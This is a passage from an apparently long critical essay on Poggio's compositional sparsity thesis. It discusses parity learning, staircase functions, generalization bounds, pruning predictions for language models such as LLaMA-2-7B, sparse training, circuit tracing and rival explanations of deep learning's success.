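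The number of training steps in the theorem still grows exponentially with k, as η^(−2(k+1)), which is a factor of about 4 million for k = 10 and η = 0.5. For the hidden parity, the random averages help less than the fixed average of 0.5, because the linear term is a product of nine random numbers, many of them close to zero. Its median size is about 3 × 10^(−7), and detecting a term that small takes roughly 10 trillion examples, almost as many as there are subsets. The benefit appears as d grows, because the linear term stays the same size while the number of subsets of ten rises, reaching about 3 × 10^33 with 10,000 bits.

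The shift has to be random. Cornacchia and her co-authors point out that for any fixed choice of averages, some function of k bits still requires more than about d² examples. They also proved that a random shift makes functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs about as easy to learn as linear functions, under mild conditions on smoothness and curvature. They have no such general guarantee for functions of several weighted sums, and earlier work they cite contains an example on which gradient training fails.

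The theorem therefore covers functions that depend on only a few inputs, but a compositionally sparse function may depend on every pixel of an image. The parity of all 100 bits, for example, needs only 99 gates, but a shift of 0.5 gives it linear terms of about 10^(−30), which are too small to detect in any training run.

Most of what Poggio means by genericity is still conjecture. Nobody has proved that natural tasks have simple components strong enough to guide training, or that deep networks can build on these components layer by layer. Poggio and Gabrieli call the principle a "critical conjecture" and say it is less established than compositional sparsity. In the draft lectures, Poggio treats it as logically inevitable, which goes further than the evidence allows. He also calls it a conjecture in the same draft, in the title of the chapter "More on Genericity Conjecture", which has a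 section on missing ingredients.

The appeal to the choice of origin doesn't close this gap. Shifting the origin generally makes a linear term nonzero, but learning depends on how large that term is. An encryption function also looks equally random from every reasonable origin, so indifference to the origin doesn't exclude it. The separate requirement of strong simple components does exclude it, but that requirement is close to assuming that the function can be learned.

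### Targets with clues along the way

*Position* cites several positive results about different parts of the problem. Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler showed in 2019 that the number of examples a deep network needs can depend on the arity of the constituents instead of the total number of inputs. But their result assumes that one can find the network that fits the data best. Other results cover functions that are sums of a few products of bits. The hidden parity is a single product, so very few examples suffice, but the method has 17 trillion unknowns, one for every candidate product.

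For staircase functions, Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues (2021) proved that training itself succeeds. An example with ten bits is

x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 + … + x1·x2·⋯·x10

Its last term is a parity of ten bits, but the earlier terms let a learner find those bits one at a time. On uniformly random inputs, x1 correlates with the output, so a learner can find it by testing each of the 100 bits. It then tests the products of x1 with each of the other 99 bits and continues this way until it has found all ten, testing 955 candidates in total. Abbe and colleagues proved that SGD, applied layer by layer to a specially designed deep network, learns such functions in polynomial time. Without the first nine terms, the learner can no longer find the bits one at a time, and the problem is again the hidden parity.

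Cornacchia and colleagues tested a staircase with missing steps, x1 + x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2·x3·x4·x5·x6, which uses six of 50 input bits. They trained all the parameters of a two-layer network with 512 hidden units together, as engineers normally do, and repeated each run ten times. On uniformly random bits, the error fell quickly at first and then stalled, because the remaining five bits have no linear terms. Giving the bits random averages shortened these plateaus, and with η = 0.5 the error fell rapidly to zero. In further runs with up to 175 input bits, training time also grew more slowly with the number of bits when the shifts were larger.

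The Random Hierarchy Model of Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues (2024) comes closer to the picture of edges, parts and objects. It is an artificial classification task in which each class can produce several pairs of high-level features, each feature can produce several pairs of lower-level features, and so on down to the input symbols. The researchers drew these rules at random and found that a deep network needs about n·m^L examples to learn the task, where n is the number of classes, m is the number of alternative pairs for each feature and L is the number of levels. With eight classes, four alternatives and four levels, that is 2,048 examples, although the rules can generate more than 8 billion inputs of 16 symbols.

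The network can learn from labels alone because pairs of symbols that stand for the same feature have the same correlation with the class. It can group these pairs, treat each group as one feature and repeat the process a level higher. The estimate of 2,048 is the number of training examples needed to distinguish these correlations from chance. Random rules nearly always produce such correlations, but if the rules worked like XOR, each pair of symbols would occur equally often in every class, and the network would have no correlations to group the pairs by.

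## What the thesis predicts about trained models, and how it has been received

Researchers know the rules of the Random Hierarchy Model because they chose them. Nobody has the computation graph for a network trained on photographs or text, so any evidence of compositional sparsity has to come from the network's design or its trained weights. Poggio interprets three common designs as ways to exploit sparse structure. He also predicts that a trained language model doesn't need most of its weights.

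### Convolution, attention and diffusion

In the 2026 Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, Poggio recalled that the thesis grew out of asking why convolutional networks do so much better than fully connected ones. He attributes this to their use of small patches rather than shared weights, as the 2017 experiment on small photographs suggested.

Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, support this view with a theorem. It limits the error on new images of a network that fits all m of its training examples. The limit grows with ρ/√m, where ρ multiplies together the sizes of the largest filter in each layer. (A filter is the set of weights a unit applies to its patch, and its size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.)

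Earlier bounds treated each layer as one large matrix. If a layer applies a filter at 100 patches, the matrix contains 100 copies of the filter and is 10 times as large as the filter by this measure. These factors multiply from layer to layer. For a binary tree with L levels, the earlier bound is larger than the new one by a factor of 2^(L(L−1)/4), which is about 3 for eight inputs and 6 million for 1,024 inputs. The new bound doesn't require patches to share weights, and Poggio concludes in his course slides that sparsity, not convolution, makes these networks generalize well.

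This conclusion goes further than the theorem. The factor of 6 million is the ratio between two upper limits for the same sparse network. A smaller upper limit for one network doesn't prove that a dense network does worse or that shared weights are useless.

Galanti and colleagues tested the theory on convolutional networks that distinguished two classes of synthetic photographs. For a network with 246,886 parameters, ρ/√m fell below 1 with more than 10,000 training images. An error rate can't exceed 1, so only a bound below 1 is informative. But the full bound is ρ/√m multiplied by a depth factor of more than 6 and a term for the size of the inputs. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds are "not practical in general".

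A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and then an MLP block, two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, processes each token separately. Transformers have no fixed patches, and Poggio conjectures that attention instead selects which tokens interact. For example, the choice between "is" and "are" after "the keys on the table" depends mainly on the word "keys", and attention can retrieve information from that word at any distance.

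Attention gives each token a score and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of that score. No weight is exactly zero, so attention selects tokens only approximately, but the approximation can be close. If three of 1,000 tokens score at least 10 points above the rest, the other 997 share at most 1.5 percent of the weight. Even when attention selects only a few tokens, the MLP block still has many inputs. In a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, it receives all 4,096.

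Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. In *A Perspective*, Poggio treats each step as a constituent function that acts on a "low-dimensional state". Yet each step takes in the whole noisy image, which is 3,072 numbers even for a 32-by-32-pixel color image. The sequence of steps is a composition, but small arity would have to come from the network inside each step. The steps do make training easier, because engineers create the noisy images by gradually adding noise to real ones and so have examples for every step, much like the labeled gates in Malach's theorem.

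### The pruning prediction

Poggio also makes a prediction about MLP blocks that he calls falsifiable. If the constituent functions have arity k, then each row and column of the block's matrices should need only k nonzero weights, up to a constant factor, however wide the layer is. Researchers should therefore be able to prune the block, setting most of its weights to zero, with minimal retraining and little loss of accuracy.

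LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model often used in pruning studies, has embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Pruning 99 percent of the weights leaves each hidden unit with about 41 inputs. That is close to the limit Poggio gave for sparsity in the Brain Inspired interview, which was about 40 binary variables, or 14 of other kinds. In a model twice as wide, leaving each unit with 41 inputs would mean pruning 99.5 percent of the weights. The thesis therefore predicts how the number of necessary weights changes with width, which no single percentage can confirm.

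The theorem doesn't imply this prediction, because it guarantees only that some sparse network computes the target function, and training may produce a different network. For example, a unit that adds up 4,096 weighted inputs has a sparse computation graph made of two-number additions, but its weights may all be nonzero. Rewriting the sum as a network of two-input units takes twelve layers instead of one.

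Poggio's prediction also depends on the choice of coordinates. In many transformers, one can rotate the embedding space and adjust every matrix to match without changing what the model computes, but this generally makes sparse matrices dense. His prediction allows only for reordering the coordinates, so he has to assume that training tends to produce coordinates in which the weights are sparse.

In his course slides, Poggio tries to bridge the gap with a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that does equally well. He assumes that training finds the best solution with the smallest weights, and concludes that pruning this solution reduces accuracy only slightly. But the bound on this reduction includes the error that pruning introduces into the weight matrices, so it is useful only if the matrices are already nearly sparse. A failed pruning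 test would refute the extra assumption about training but not the theorem.

### What pruning studies have found

Poggio thinks the prediction fits evidence that language models can lose "up to 99%" of their weights in some regimes without significant harm. He cites no study for this, and recent results don't support it.

*The Unseen Frontier* (2025) puts the limit of conventional pruning methods at 50 to 60 percent sparsity and introduces a method, ELSA, that reaches 90 percent. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that models pruned to 50 percent retained up to 95 percent of their original accuracy in mathematics and coding, without retraining. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached 99 percent by pruning in stages while continuing to train the model.

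They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if 20 tokens were equally likely. Unpruned, LLaMA-2-7B usually scores between 5 and 5.5 on Wikipedia text. At 99 percent sparsity it scored 19.67, which is nearly two more bits of uncertainty per token. The table also includes a one-step pruning result from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) and results from *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) for a small reasoning model, whose performance fell at much lower sparsity.

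| Model | Weights removed | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, pruned in stages | 95% | perplexity 13.48 | Jang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B, pruned in stages | 99% | perplexity 19.67 | Jang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B, pruned in one step | 99% | perplexity 124,000 | *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50% | harder mathematics: 68% correct, against 89% at 10% sparsity | *To Reason but Not to Stop* |
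| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60% | harder mathematics: 20% correct | *To Reason but Not to Stop* |

In the last case, the model usually failed because it never stopped reasoning. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) found that most methods that delete whole units instead of single weights also break down at high sparsity, and its own method could not prune the smaller Qwen3 models to 99 percent sparsity.

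These failures don't refute the prediction, because a better pruning method may succeed. For example, at 99 percent sparsity, one-step pruning gave LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity about 6,000 times as high as pruning in stages did. Poggio also requires the pruning to align with the compositional structure, so he could blame any failure on poor alignment. A clearer test would prune the MLP blocks of increasingly wide models, with the same retraining and the same permitted loss of accuracy, and count the weights left per unit. The results would support Poggio if that number stayed constant as the models got wider, but would be evidence against him if the percentage of weights left stayed constant instead.

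### Sparse training and the Dallas circuit

Engineers can also impose sparsity during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares models trained to have mostly zero weights with dense models that have a similar training loss. For several simple tasks, the researchers isolated the smallest part of each model that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in sparse models have an understandable role, which was not true of dense models. Sparse networks can therefore model language to some extent, but ordinary training doesn't seem to find them.

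Dense training may still help produce a sparse model. According to *The Journey Matters* (2025), the loss of a model pruned during training depends on its average parameter count over the run. If the count falls steadily from 1 billion to 200 million, the model should do about as well as a dense one with 600 million. This fits Poggio's view that training needs more parameters than the final solution, although a threefold saving is far from what he predicts.

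Poggio also points out that only a small fraction of an MLP block's hidden units are active on any given input. But different inputs activate different units, so this doesn't mean that any unit can be deleted.

*Position* cites the Dallas experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) as evidence of composition inside a trained model. They traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, influenced one another and the answer. The model reached "Austin" through features for "Texas" and "capital", so it had apparently not just recalled a memorized link from Dallas to Austin.

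This is good evidence that the model composed two meaningful steps. It is weaker evidence for compositional sparsity, because a lookup table that paired Dallas directly with Austin would also have a sparse graph. The experiment also doesn't establish that each step takes only a few inputs, since a feature may depend on thousands of numbers. Testing whether the same Texas-to-Austin step handles questions about Houston would be more informative. Poggio conjectures that pretrained language models usually don't reuse components this way.

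### Rival explanations

*Position* discusses two other accounts of how networks escape the curse of dimensionality. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data fill only a low-dimensional part of the input space. Photographs of one face, for example, might vary only in three angles of the head and two numbers for the lighting. With m = 1 and an error of 0.1, a function of five variables needs about 100,000 parameters, however many pixels there are. The network must still compute those five variables from the pixels, and it is an open question whether it can learn to do so efficiently for complex data.

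The manifold hypothesis is about the inputs, whereas compositional sparsity is about the rule that connects inputs to outputs. If 1,000 inputs vary independently, they don't lie on any low-dimensional manifold, but a binary-tree function of them is still compositionally sparse. In the Brain Inspired interview, Poggio called the two views "rather equivalent", though he added that he hadn't done the mathematics. Experiments with artificial data could test which explanation is better by varying the dimension of the data and the arity of the rule independently. The results would favor the manifold hypothesis if the number of examples a network needs rises mainly with the dimension, and Poggio's explanation if it rises mainly with the arity.

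In a multi-index model, the output depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. It can be written as f(x) = g(Lx), where L turns d inputs into r numbers and r is much smaller than d. Training first searches for the right sums and then fits g. Much of the theory covers only two-layer networks or training methods that engineers rarely use. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026), which Poggio co-authored, treats these models as a special case of compositional sparsity.

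The special case of multi-index models leads to a stronger, testable prediction. A function's gradient lists how much the output responds to a slight change in each of the d inputs. In these models, the gradients at all points lie in the same r-dimensional space. The product of 1,000 inputs is compositionally sparse, but its gradients span all 1,000 dimensions.

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that physics explains why deep networks work well. Physical laws tend to be simple, symmetric and local, and nature often produces data through a hierarchy of steps that a deep network can undo one by one. Poggio now has a related theorem that if influences travel at a finite speed, the state of a system after T time steps has a computation graph of depth T in which each node has only a few inputs. The graph resembles a table recording each step of a Turing machine's computation,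 with places in space instead of cells on a tape.

Both arguments go from causes to observations, while a network that looks for tumors has to infer the cause from the image. Working backward can be much harder, as with the one-way functions of cryptography. The physical explanation also predicts that networks will do best on data from natural processes, so their success with computer code and formal mathematics fits Poggio's account more easily.

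### Reception

Other researchers had assumed compositional sparsity for years before *Position* urged theorists to adopt it. Poggio points to work by the statisticians Johannes Schmidt-Hieber (2020) and Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer (2021) on functions composed of simpler ones. The mathematician Wolfgang Dahmen applied compositional sparsity to transport equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or particles move. Solutions to these equations often don't depend smoothly on the equations' parameters, so methods that rely on smoothness do poorly. Dahmen showed that the solutions inherit sparsity from the problem's data, so deep networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality.

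These researchers assume or prove compositional sparsity for particular classes of functions, so they don't need Poggio's broader claim that every efficiently computable function has it. The 2024 paper on statistical decision theory disputed that broader claim with its example of many bodies under gravity.

Poggio told Brain Inspired that leading researchers at a company like OpenAI would probably say they don't need theory. He admitted he had no good argument that theory will matter as much for AI as it did for electricity, and compared his faith in theory to Pascal's wager.

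### Forecasts about brains and scaling

Poggio is unsure whether emotion and bodily regulation are efficiently computable, so he suggests they may be harder for computers to reproduce than language and abstract thought. The cortex may be compositional, while evolutionarily older parts of the brain may not be. In the Brain Inspired interview he called this a "bit science fiction", said he thought it unlikely, and knew of no evidence for it from comparisons between species.

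Poggio gave the weather as an example of a process that is probably not efficiently computable, because longer forecasts require exponentially more precise measurements. But the number of bits per measurement grows only in proportion to the forecast's length. If errors double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements 1,024 times as precise, or ten more bits for each. Poggio's definition of efficient computation counts bits, so chaos alone doesn't rule out computing the weather efficiently. His theorem about physics also counts against the forecast, since signals in the older parts of the brain travel at finite speed too.

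In a note at the front of the draft lectures, Poggio writes that "scaling laws alone will hit a wall". Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. His theorem doesn't imply such a wall. It guarantees that a network of polynomial size exists for every efficiently computable task, which is, if anything, a reason to expect larger networks to keep improving. The cryptographic limits on learning apply to certain functions at any scale, and don't indicate where progress on ordinary tasks would stop. Through 2026, AI models continued to improve rapidly and no wall was apparent, but developers changed their training methods as well as the scale, so it is unclear what scaling alone would have achieved.
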